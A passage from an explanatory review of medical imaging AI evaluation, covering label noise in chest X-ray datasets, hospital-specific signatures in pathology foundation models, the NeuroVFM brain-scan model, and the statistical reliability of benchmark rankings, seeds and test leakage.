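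Changes in image quality also affect the detection of some findings more than others. Cohen and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. If an X-ray covers 40 centimetres, a nodule one centimetre wide is then about 6 pixels across, while the heart is more than ten times as wide. A blurrier scanner could hide the nodule but leave the outline of the heart clear. A change in the images alone could therefore make detection worse for some findings and not others, so uneven results are weaker evidence for a difference in labels than Cohen and colleagues suggest. The pneumonia results are better evidence, because image quality would not easily explain why pneumonia predictions failed at NIH in particular while predictions of an enlarged heart transferred well.

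Oakden-Rayner's figures only partly fit the label explanation. Effusion had fairly accurate labels at NIH and transferred well, while infiltration had poor labels and transferred badly. But oedema was among the findings that transferred best, although its labels were hardly better than those for infiltration under the clinical rule (40 against 36 per cent). Emphysema also transferred reasonably well, although most of its NIH labels referred to a different condition.

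Cohen and colleagues used only one architecture, so another network might have done better on the findings where theirs failed. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven convolutional networks on each of the four large datasets and tested them on the other three. They excluded infiltration as too ambiguous and used only X-rays taken from back to front, yet AUC still fell sharply in most cases. The same program had labelled both MIMIC and CheXpert, but models trained on MIMIC scored between 0.498 and 0.582 on CheXpert, so using the same labelling software is evidently not enough to make a model transfer.

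Rafferty and Rajan conclude that dataset design, rather than architecture, is the dominant constraint, but their results support this only weakly. Averaged over the external tests, the architecture spread is about 0.17 and the data effect about 0.19. The study compares seven architectures but only three outside training sets, which would tend to make architecture look more important, so the data may matter somewhat more than these figures suggest. But each network was trained with only one seed, and some results look unstable. Trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, ResNet-50 scored 0.590, while ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same design, scored 0.880, higher than its score on CheXpert itself. The study also averages its scores over six findings, so it cannot show whether changing the network would have prevented the failure on pneumonia in particular.

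### Changing only the labels

In the Cambridge study, Fytas and colleagues isolated the effect of the test labels by scoring the same models on the same patients against two sets of labels. Radiologists made one set from the images alone, with a senior radiologist settling disagreements, and the same radiologists made the other from the reports alone. For consolidation, the mean AUC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. For lung opacity, it was 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.74. The drop for consolidation is larger than the median loss of 0.03 to 0.04 in recent external tests of CT and MRI models. The model that ranked first for consolidation against the image labels ranked 13th against the report labels.

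Across 12 types of finding, 59 per cent of the findings that readers marked as present on the images counted as negative in the reports, and 40 per cent of the findings in the reports were marked as absent on the images. For consolidation, the two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on what the reports said (a kappa of 0.94), but agreement between the reports and the images was only 0.22. Radiologists often rely on the patient's history to call a shadow consolidation rather than simply an opacity, and the report reflects that history but the image does not. Fytas and colleagues therefore regard neither set of labels as the true one. Image labels suit a test of whether a model detects what is visible in the image, and report labels suit a test of whether its output agrees with the diagnosis made in context.

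To measure how much bad training labels contribute to the generalisation gap, researchers would have to correct the labels, retrain the same network and test it elsewhere, as Bassi and colleagues did for the aorta. Recent work on report labels has not done this. Li and colleagues trained the same network on a language model's labels and on curated ones, and the language model's labels gave the higher AUC (0.874 against 0.858), but only in an internal test. *Med-AR* (2026) reports that several language models agreed with one another when labelling the same X-ray reports (average kappa about 0.83), but warns that without expert labels for comparison, this does not show that they were right.

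Li and colleagues also retrained their model on a hospital's own scans, which raised its AUC there from 0.705 to 0.821. They recommend such retraining because hospitals differ in their diagnostic thresholds and vocabulary. Cohen and colleagues advise against it because the model may only adapt to local biases that don't match what the images show. The better advice depends on why the local labels differ. If a hospital's radiologists deliberately report only large hernias, a model that learns this becomes more useful to them. If the hospital's software misreads negations, retraining raises the measured score but makes the model worse. Retraining also adapts the model to local scanners and patients, so the gain of 0.116 doesn't measure concept shift alone.

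### How flawed test labels make a good model look bad

Suppose a model is right about every patient at a new hospital, but the software that labels the test set makes mistakes. Let π be the share of patients who are ill, s the software's sensitivity and c its specificity. The model's measured sensitivity is then the share of positive labels that belong to ill patients:

measured sensitivity = πs / [πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)].

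With 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, software with perfect sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity labels all 100 correctly and adds 90 healthy people. The perfect model flags only the 100, so it seems to miss 90 of 190 cases. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, obtained the same figure of about 53 per cent in a simulation. (Their abstract gives the software's specificity as 95 per cent, but the formula and their results section require 90.)

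False positive labels also lower the AUC. If the model cannot distinguish healthy people with these labels from other healthy people, it ranks them higher only half the time. The table gives the results for a perfect model and the same software at three disease rates.

| Share of patients who are ill | Measured sensitivity | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.76 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.55 |

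The AUC does not depend on how common a disease is when the labels are correct, but it does when they are flawed. If the same software labelled test sets from two hospitals, one where 30 per cent of patients are ill and one where 10 per cent are, a perfect model would appear to have a generalisation gap of 0.14. Cases missed by the labelling software matter more when most patients are ill. Chavoshi and colleagues found that at a disease rate of 90 per cent, labelling software with 90 per cent sensitivity lowered a perfect model's measured specificity to about 53 per cent.

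These calculations assume that the model's errors are independent of the software's. A model trained on the software's labels may have learned to repeat its mistakes, and then flawed test labels make the model look better than it is. Oakden-Rayner calls this failing silently. This is most likely in an internal test, where the training and test labels share faults. If the external labels have different faults, copying the old ones no longer raises the score, so the measured gap can be too large both because the internal score is too high and because the external score is too low.

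Oakden-Rayner recommends that anyone who releases a large dataset also provide a smaller test set that experts have labelled by looking at the images. This would expose copied mistakes, but a small test set contains few cases of rare diseases. Fytas and colleagues labelled 650 X-rays from Cambridge and 735 from MIMIC, but had to limit their main comparison to four of the 12 findings because the others had too few positive cases.

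## Do large pretrained models change the answer?

Expert labels are scarce, but hospital archives hold millions of scans that nobody has labelled for research. A large pretrained model, often called a foundation model, learns from such images first and needs labels only for the last step. If this works well, the composition and labelling of each small training set should matter less. But pretraining also adds a second dataset, so a gain that seems to come from a better model may come from more data.

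### Learning from images without labels

The part of the network that developers pretrain is the encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Without labels, the training task has to come from the images themselves or from text that already accompanies them. Three kinds of task are common:

- **Predicting hidden parts.** The brain-scan model NeuroVFM hides about 85 per cent of a scan. From the visible rest, it predicts the embedding of the hidden part, and training reduces the distance between this prediction and the embedding that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full scan. To predict well, the encoder has to pick up regularities of anatomy.
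- **Matching views.** The encoder learns to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same image. DINOv2, the method behind most recent pathology models, relies partly on this.
- **Matching images to text.** In a batch of N scans with their reports, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the embeddings of scan i and report j. Training lowers the average over i of −ln[exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)], where τ controls how heavily close competitors count. The loss is small when each scan is most similar to its own report.

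Developers then usually freeze the encoder and train a small classifier, called a probe, on labelled embeddings. If an embedding has 768 numbers, a linear probe for one disease has 769 weights to learn, whereas a standard transformer encoder has about 86 million.

Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, measured how many labels good pretraining saves. For each diagnosis, they fitted the line F1 = α + β log₁₀ n, where n is the number of positive training examples. If two encoders have the same β but one has an α lower by δ, that encoder needs 10^(δ/β) times as many positive examples to reach the same F1 score. With β = 0.20 and δ = 0.06, for instance, it needs twice as many. AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026) reports that Kondepudi and colleagues' model, NeuroVFM, in some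 cases needed less than half as many labelled examples of rare conditions as its competitors.

### Why the comparison becomes harder

Pretrained models can also differ in their pretraining data and pretraining method. Suppose a convolutional network pretrained on photographs scores 0.80 at a new hospital, and a transformer pretrained on a million tissue slides scores 0.88. If the convolutional network would have scored 0.87 after pretraining on the same slides, nearly all of the gain comes from the data. Checking this requires pretraining the convolutional network on those slides, which few groups can afford to do.

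Released models usually differ in several ways at once. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) includes both NeuroVFM, a transformer pretrained on 5.24 million routine hospital volumes, and Neuro-SimCLR, a ResNet-18 pretrained on 44,958 scans from 11 public datasets. A difference in their results could come from the architecture, the amount of data, the kind of data or the pretraining method. When a model is also trained on text, the cause is even harder to identify, because a report describes what a doctor saw and so acts as a rough label.

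### Can pathology models recognise the hospital?

Pathology laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan slices of tissue, and the pretraining tasks don't require an encoder to ignore these differences. Two crops of one slide share the same stain, so its colour helps the encoder match them unless developers randomly change the colours during training.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public pathology models. They took 2,000 small images, or patches, from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier on the embeddings identified the centre with an accuracy of 93 to 99 per cent, but the cancer type with only 69 to 83 per cent.

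They also proposed a robustness index. For each of the n patches, it looks at the k = 50 patches with the most similar embeddings:

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ),

where y is the cancer type, c is the centre, i runs over the patches and j over the 50 neighbours of each. The symbol 1(·) counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An index below 1 means that neighbours share the centre more often than the cancer type. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h and the first Virchow scored 0.93, Phikon 0.84, and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74.

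When Phikon-v2's embeddings led to the wrong cancer type for a patch, the patch's closest neighbours of that wrong type came from its own centre in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. This links the hospital signature to classification errors, which the index alone does not do.

Scores near 1 are hard to interpret, because a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts in both sums. Suppose 38 of 50 neighbours share both, 2 share only the cancer type, 7 share only the centre and 3 share neither. The index is 40/45, or 0.89, which looks nearly balanced. An encoder that scattered the patches at random would also score about 1, since a random patch in this dataset is as likely to share the cancer type as the centre.

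Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, used a stricter index in their benchmark, PathoROB. It keeps only the neighbours for which biology and centre conflict:

R = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and OS counts neighbours with different biology from the same centre. In the example, this gives 2/9, or 0.22. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so the two versions of the index are not comparable.

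PathoROB has four datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 centres. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models and found shortcomings in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. This is the same shortcut as in the pneumonia X-rays, except that the encoder had picked up features specific to the hospital before anyone supplied a label.

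The stricter index can leave out most of a dataset. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined Camelyon, a PathoROB dataset of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch centres. Only 10 to 46 per cent of its patches contribute to the index, depending on the model, because the others have no conflicting neighbours among those the index examines. Grisi and colleagues instead measured, for every patch, whether patches with the same biology from other centres lie closer than patches with different biology from the same centre. The ranking of 20 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.95), but the new measure also shows how many patches are at risk. Patches with different biology from the same centre were at least as close for 13 per cent of patches with Virchow2, the best model, and for 99 per cent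 with Hibou-L.

### What reduces the hospital signature?

*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* reports that stain normalisation, which recolours images to a common standard, does not remove the signatures. Kömen and colleagues combined it with batch correction, which adjusts the embeddings for differences between centres, and reduced the errors without eliminating them. De Jong and colleagues doubt that any later correction can fully succeed, because centres treat different patients and removing every trace of the centre may also remove some signs of cancer.

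Training the encoder further has worked better. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) applied the same fine-tuning recipe to ten models without changing their architectures. The table gives the PathoROB index for seven of them, averaged over three datasets and for Camelyon alone.

| Model | Average, before | Average, after | Camelyon, before | Camelyon, after |
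|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.918 | 0.862 | 0.926 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.478 | 0.907 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |

Every model improved, although none of the fine-tuning images came from the five Camelyon centres. Eight of the ten models started between 0.622 and 0.886 and finished between 0.868 and 0.924. Most of the difference between these eight therefore came from the methods and data their developers had used to train them, rather than from the networks' architecture. Phikon stayed far behind, but its size is unlikely to be the reason, because AquaViT, a transformer of the same standard size, reached 0.875. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner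 bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a similar result with another recipe, which raised every model's index by 0.048 to 0.366, with scores converging towards 0.9.

Fine-tuning adds new images as well as a new training objective, so these results separate the effect of architecture from those of data and training configuration, but do not separate the last two from each other. Prediction also improved much less than the robustness index. The average score of Filiot and colleagues' models on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting mutations, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Prediction may have improved less because ordinary tests seldom include cases where features of the hospital and signs of the disease would lead to different predictions.

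Filiot and colleagues' plots suggest that much of the signature comes from the scanner. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon patches formed one cluster for the three centres that shared a scanner model and a separate one for each of the other two. A more varied labelled set can help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found that several pretrained models performed fairly well on new stains and scanners, particularly after the researchers added a few slides with varied stains to the training set.

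### A brain-imaging model trained on routine scans

Kondepudi and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) pretrained NeuroVFM on 566,915 MRI and CT studies from two decades of routine care at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They argue that models should learn directly from the data hospitals produce every day, with little selection, instead of from the internet or small research collections.

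One study compared NeuroVFM with five other encoders by freezing all six and training the same type of probe on each, using the same Michigan labels. A language model had extracted these labels from radiology reports.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Main differences from NeuroVFM |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | Michigan scans | Reconstructs the hidden image itself, not its embedding |
| DINOv2 | Michigan scans, as single slices | Two-dimensional network, different method |
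| HLIP | 444,188 Michigan studies with reports | Learns from text |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion everyday images | Two-dimensional network, different data and method |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million captioned images from medical papers | Two-dimensional network, different data and method |

The test covered more than 21,000 head CTs and 29,000 brain MRIs from the year after the pretraining data ended. NeuroVFM averaged an AUC of 0.927 over 82 CT diagnoses and 0.925 over 74 MRI diagnoses, outperforming the other encoders.

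NeuroVFM differs from the internet-trained models, DINOv3 and BiomedCLIP, in architecture as well as training data. All three are transformers of the same nominal size, but NeuroVFM processes volumes, while the other two process slices one at a time. NeuroVFM also beat the VideoMAE and DINOv2 encoders trained on Michigan's own scans, so part of its lead over DINOv3 probably comes from its training method or three-dimensional design rather than its data. Comparing the Michigan-trained DINOv2 with DINOv3 would better isolate the effect of the data, since both process slices and use related methods, but Kondepudi and colleagues used DINOv2 to compare pretraining methods.

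The evidence is even weaker on how routine data compare with curated data, because none of the five alternatives was trained on curated research scans. Testing this would require pretraining the same encoder on equal numbers of routine and research scans. At most, the results show that pretraining on a hospital's own brain scans works better than pretraining on internet images when the test patients come from the same health system. Because the patients share a health system, this is an internal test, although a large and realistic one.

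In a separate experiment, Kondepudi and colleagues varied data and architecture one at a time. They pretrained on 5, 10 and 25 per cent of the scans as well as the full set, and tried three sizes of the same transformer. Performance rose with both the amount of data and the size of the network. The experiment cannot rank architecture families, because all the networks were transformers. The extra scans came from the same health system, so it measures the value of more data rather than more varied data.

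The comparison with commercial chatbots is an even weaker test of pretraining data. Kondepudi and colleagues connected NeuroVFM to an open language model and trained the combined system on about 270,000 Michigan studies with summaries of their reports. They then compared it with GPT-5, a general model from 2025, which had no such training and received only selected slices. AZoLifeSciences reports that in a week-long trial on more than 1,100 scans, the NeuroVFM system sorted urgent from non-urgent cases with 92.6 per cent accuracy, against 71.2 per cent for a system based on GPT-5. The NeuroVFM system still missed critical findings in 21 of the 155 patients who had them.

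### Is medical pretraining better than general pretraining at new sites?

Kondepudi and colleagues also used eight public datasets, but for most they trained a new probe on part of the same dataset. The exception was dementia, where they trained probes to recognise Alzheimer's disease on scans from ADNI, a large research cohort, and tested them without further training on two other cohorts, AIBL and OASIS-1. NeuroVFM transferred well, but DINOv3, which was trained on everyday images, did about as well.

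In this external test, pretraining on millions of brain scans gave no clear advantage. Alzheimer's disease shrinks parts of the brain, and general-purpose features may capture such changes in shape well enough. The result may not extend to small or subtle lesions. NeuroVFM outperformed the internet-trained encoders by a wide margin on nearly all the other public tasks, though BiomedCLIP was slightly better at estimating age from MRI.

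Grisi and colleagues compared 20 pathology models with DINOv2-B, a control pretrained on natural images. On Camelyon, DINOv2-B had a PathoROB index of 0.561, higher than that of 12 of the pathology models. It was also the worst of the 21 at telling tumour from normal tissue (a balanced accuracy of 0.919, against 0.926 to 0.988), so part of its robustness may come from capturing less detail of every kind. Still, pretraining on tissue can evidently make an encoder more sensitive to which hospital an image came from than pretraining on photographs does. MedSigLIP's poor result on outside brain tumour images is consistent with this, although its settings differed from those of the models it was compared with.

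### The case for scale

Pretraining an encoder on slides from many laboratories exposes it to many stains and scanners, so images from a new hospital should differ less from its training data. The encoder also learns its features from this broad collection, so the small labelled set is used only to fit the probe. The final model should therefore depend less on the peculiarities of one hospital, especially for rare diseases, for which no single hospital has many cases.

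The PathoROB results offer some support. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between training data size and model robustness. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models that learned from both images and text. These properties tend to occur together, so the correlation cannot show which one helps. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that data diversity matters more than volume.

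*Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest example, a transformer with 2 billion parameters pretrained on 5.5 million slides from three institutions. Its PathoROB index is 0.940 on Camelyon and 0.928 on average over three datasets, compared with 0.785 and 0.850 for the earlier Atlas model. The team enlarged the dataset, enlarged the network and improved the training recipe all at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. Several team members also helped create PathoROB, and the team could see PathoROB results while developing the model.

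Alber and colleagues trained two smaller versions of Atlas 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, to imitate the large model, and report that both were also more robust than the competing models. This suggests that a small network can achieve much of a large one's robustness, although in this case it needed the large one to learn from.

Other results show that scale does not guarantee robustness and is not always necessary for it. Hibou-L is larger than Hibou-B but less robust on Camelyon. Midnight-12k, which was trained on about 12,000 public slides, averaged 0.924 after Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned it, practically the same as Atlas 2. The fine-tuning used additional images, but the result suggests that training aimed directly at differences between laboratories can replace a great deal of general data.

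For a team with a small labelled dataset, a robust encoder reduces but does not remove the risk from a poor mix of hospitals, because even a linear probe can learn the hospital shortcut. The team still has to balance its own cases, and it has another reason to examine data it did not collect.

Pretraining also makes it harder to tell whether an external test is really external. Midnight-12k was pretrained only on TCGA slides, and Grisi and colleagues warn that this may have helped it rank first on a benchmark also made from them. They also note that some developers only partly disclose their pretraining data, so overlap with test collections can go unnoticed. Testing on scans made after pretraining ended, as at Michigan, rules out repeated images, but the test is external only if the pretraining data also included nothing from that hospital.

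## Can a benchmark ranking show which model is better?

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled images with a fixed metric, such as accuracy or the Dice score. Researchers run their models on the test images, and a table ranks the models by score. The test images are a sample of those the models could be used on, so another sample from the same hospitals would give slightly different scores and perhaps a different ranking.

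### A gain of one percentage point on 500 images

If a model classifies a share p of all possible images correctly, its accuracy on n random test images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's true accuracy is 90 per cent, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 500 test images is 1.3 percentage points, so about 95 per cent of such test sets would give an accuracy between 87.4 and 92.6 per cent. Suppose a new model gets 455 images right (91 per cent) and an old one gets 450 right (90 per cent). If each model had its own 500 test images, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points, nearly twice the one-point gain.

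Benchmarks normally test both models on the same images, so an image that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy. If, out of n images, only the new model is right on b and only the old one is right on c, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. The same five extra correct answers are therefore weaker evidence when the models disagree more often. The last column of the table gives the probability that the old model is really at least as good as the new one, calculated with the method from *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025).

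| Only the new model is right | Only the old model is right | Standard error of the difference | Probability that the old model is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 images | 0 images | 0.4 points | 2% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 25 | 20 | 1.3 | 23% |
| 50 | 45 | 1.9 | 30% |

In the bottom row, the models never fail on the same image. If a paper gives only the two accuracies, readers cannot tell which row applies.

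### Claims of superiority in 347 papers

Christodoulou and colleagues examined 126 classification papers and 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80 per cent claimed that their method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13 per cent of the classification papers and 10 per cent of the segmentation papers used a significance test. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. The median lead over the second-best method was one percentage point in both groups.

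For each paper with enough published detail, they estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning that the second-ranked method is really as good as the first or better. For accuracy, the calculation starts by treating all possible rates of agreement and disagreement between the two models as equally likely, then updates them using the test results. For the Dice score, the probability is

F(−d√n / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)),

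where d is the lead, n is the number of test images, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across images, r is the correlation between those scores, and F is the cumulative Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. A higher r makes the lead more convincing, because both methods then find the same scans hard and the difficulty cancels out. Take a lead of 0.01 on 62 scans and a standard deviation of 0.197, the value that Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, inferred when they reproduced the analysis. The probability of a false claim is 31 per cent if r is 0.67 and 19 per cent if r is 0.9.

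Forty-three classification papers and 131 segmentation papers reported the numbers needed to calculate the probability of a false claim. This probability exceeded 5 per cent in 86 per cent of the classification papers and 53 per cent of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30 per cent in 58 per cent of the classification papers and 25 per cent of the segmentation papers. It cannot exceed 50 per cent for any claim, because the first-ranked method did score higher. Taken at face value, the results therefore imply that between 9 and 23 per cent of the segmentation claims are false, and between 19 and 38 per cent of the classification claims, rather than 86 per cent.

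The papers did not report how far their models agreed, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other datasets. For segmentation, they used 0.67, the median correlation between 19 methods in a public competition with ten tasks. For classification, they ran five architectures on 12 other tasks and found that two models were both right on a median of 67 per cent of images.

The classification figure of 67 per cent transfers badly to more accurate models. If two models have accuracies of 91 and 90 per cent, they must both be right on at least 81 per cent of images, so 67 per cent is impossible. The researchers then used the nearest possible value, here 81 per cent, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where the models share no errors. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the method probably overstates the risk of a false claim when both models are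 accurate. The researchers repeated the analysis with the 25th and 75th percentiles of agreement and reached the same conclusion. But even at the 75th percentile, 83 per cent, these two models would share only 10 errors, out of 45 for one and 50 for the other.

The main conclusion holds despite this objection. With 500 images and a one-point lead, the probability of a false claim drops below 5 per cent only if the two models disagree on seven images or fewer. The estimate also leaves out other reasons for doubt, such as researchers trying many versions of a method and reporting the best.

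Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that confirming a one-point lead requires a test set at least eight times the median size for classification, and ten times for segmentation. The size required again depends on how often the models agree. If they disagreed on only 3 per cent of images, as in the second row of the table, 1,000 images would be enough.

### How stable is a whole ranking?

Researchers often use the bootstrap to test a ranking of many models. They draw cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size. They then recompute the ranking on the new set and repeat the process, usually a thousand times or more.

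Some winners keep first place much more consistently than others when the test data are resampled. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition to detect early cancer in the gullet, in which the winning team came first in only 60 per cent of the resampled sets. Under another metric, a different team came first most often. In *TriALS* (2026), a competition to outline liver tumours on CT, one team came first in every resample of the contrast-enhanced scans, whether the test data came from China, Egypt or an external source.

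Lower rankings are usually less certain. In an eye-disease competition, *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) found that the top two teams were clearly separated, but the confidence intervals for third to ninth place overlapped heavily. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) recommends reading such rankings as tiers rather than exact positions.

*PubTables-v2* (2025), a benchmark from outside medicine, shows how test size affects a ranking. It ranks models that extract tables from documents, using 7,680 test pages. In random subsets of 63 pages, close to the median test size in the MICCAI segmentation papers, about 90 per cent of all pairs of models kept their order, but only 67 per cent of pairs next to each other in the ranking did. The complete ranking stayed the same in fewer than 1 per cent of these subsets, and in only a third of subsets of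 4,000 pages.

No single test set size is large enough for every benchmark. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied 24 medical tasks and found that a reliable confidence interval can require anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending partly on the metric and how researchers average it. Isensee and colleagues' suitability ratio addresses a related problem by comparing the differences between methods on a dataset with the variation between folds.

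### The same network with another random seed

The bootstrap changes the test images but keeps the trained models fixed. A paper that proposes a new architecture usually makes a broader claim, that training it again would again produce a better model. Sanchez and colleagues therefore add the seed noise of the two methods, δ₁ and δ₂, to the standard error of the difference:

SE² = SE²(test images) + δ₁² + δ₂².

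More test images shrink only the first term. Sanchez and colleagues take 0.01 as a typical value of δ, from earlier studies with a range of 0.002 to 0.024. At that value, the standard error cannot fall below 0.014, and a one-point lead has at least a 24 per cent probability of being false, however large the test set. With one run of each method, the lead would have to exceed 2.3 points to bring that probability below 5 per cent. Averaging six runs of each method would reduce the probability for a one-point lead to about 4 per cent on a very large test set. The figures for seed noise come from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect the noise to be lower on larger ones.

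The random seed can matter more when a model is tested on images from a new source. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may still behave differently on data from other sources. The training images may contain several cues that predict the label equally well, and chance influences which ones a network relies on.

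D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks had the same architecture, data and training configuration, and differed only in the random seed for the final stage of training. They performed similarly on images from familiar cameras. On a type of camera missing from the training data, their AUCs varied more, and so did the match between their predicted probabilities and the actual rate of disease. Part of this spread may be sampling error, because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, which would make chance differences between the networks about 3.6 times as large. D'Amour and colleagues also found that otherwise identical classifiers of skin conditions diverged across skin types.

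The performance of Akhtar and colleagues' tuberculosis model also varied much more between random seeds on external images, so an external ranking based on one seed per architecture may partly reflect which architecture happened to get a favourable seed.

### Reused and leaked test images

All these calculations assume that the test images had no influence on the model. Asare lists three common ways this assumption fails: the same image appears in both the training and test data, different images of the same patient appear in both, or developers use the test data to choose a model or a threshold.

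Choosing the model with the best test score inflates that score, even if no model was trained on the test data. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a network, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, on 500 images. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 92.5 per cent on average. The inflation is smaller if the versions mostly fail on the same images, and it can be larger if the team uses each score to design the next version. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a theoretical result that a developer who adapts a model to its test score i times, using N test images, can inflate the score in proportion to √(i/N).

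Reusing a test set seems to do less harm in practice than theory allows. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used collections of everyday images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models held. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images rather than to reuse. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that also found little sign of overfitting to the test data. These results are less reassuring for medical benchmarks with 62 or 500 test images, because a modelling choice is more likely to score well by chance on a smaller test set.

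Scores can rise considerably when images from the same patient appear in both the training and test data. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) trained and tested four convolutional networks on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, splitting the data in two ways. The first split kept each patient's slices together. The second divided slices at random, with the same number of images of each tumour type in every fold, and raised balanced accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points. The best and worst networks were only 2.1 points apart when patients were kept separate, so a comparison between two papers that split their data differently could easily favour the worse network.

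Patient overlap had little consistent effect on the networks' ranking. ResNet-50 moved ahead of DenseNet-121 when patients overlapped, but this did not recur in three new data splits or with two new training seeds. Leakage that helps every network by a similar amount inflates their scores but leaves their ranking mostly unchanged.

Copied images had a less obvious effect in another set of brain tumour scans. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 28.8 per cent of its 1,600 official test images had a near-copy in the training data. When they removed these images from the test, the average balanced accuracy of nine networks rose by 0.9 points and the networks' ranking hardly changed. They conclude that a score can stay stable even on a badly contaminated benchmark. However, the removed images may have been harder than the rest, which would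 hide any benefit from training on their near-copies. Retraining the networks without the near-copies would be a better test of their effect.

The ranking did change on an external test of 559 images from another collection, left after removing images shared with the original. ConvNeXt fell from first place to seventh, and ResNet-18 rose from eighth to third. Some of the new collection's labels are unreliable, so the external ranking is not necessarily the right one, but the results after removing duplicates from the original test did not indicate that the ranking would change.

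A test set that shares no patients with the training data may still not be external, because both can include patients from the same hospitals. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared the training data of pathology models with four benchmarks made from the TCGA collection. Overlap by hospital was always higher than overlap by case, and hospital overlap remained even where developers seemed to have removed the shared cases.

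### Repeated splits and shared tests

Researchers can reduce sampling error without collecting more images by using a form of cross-validation in which they train and test on many random splits of the data and average the scores. Because the test sets overlap, 20 repetitions reduce the error less than 20 separate test sets would, but *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) shows that they reduce it more than many researchers assume.

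Their measure, the sample gain, is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. For K repetitions, it is roughly

K/(1 + (K − 1)ω).

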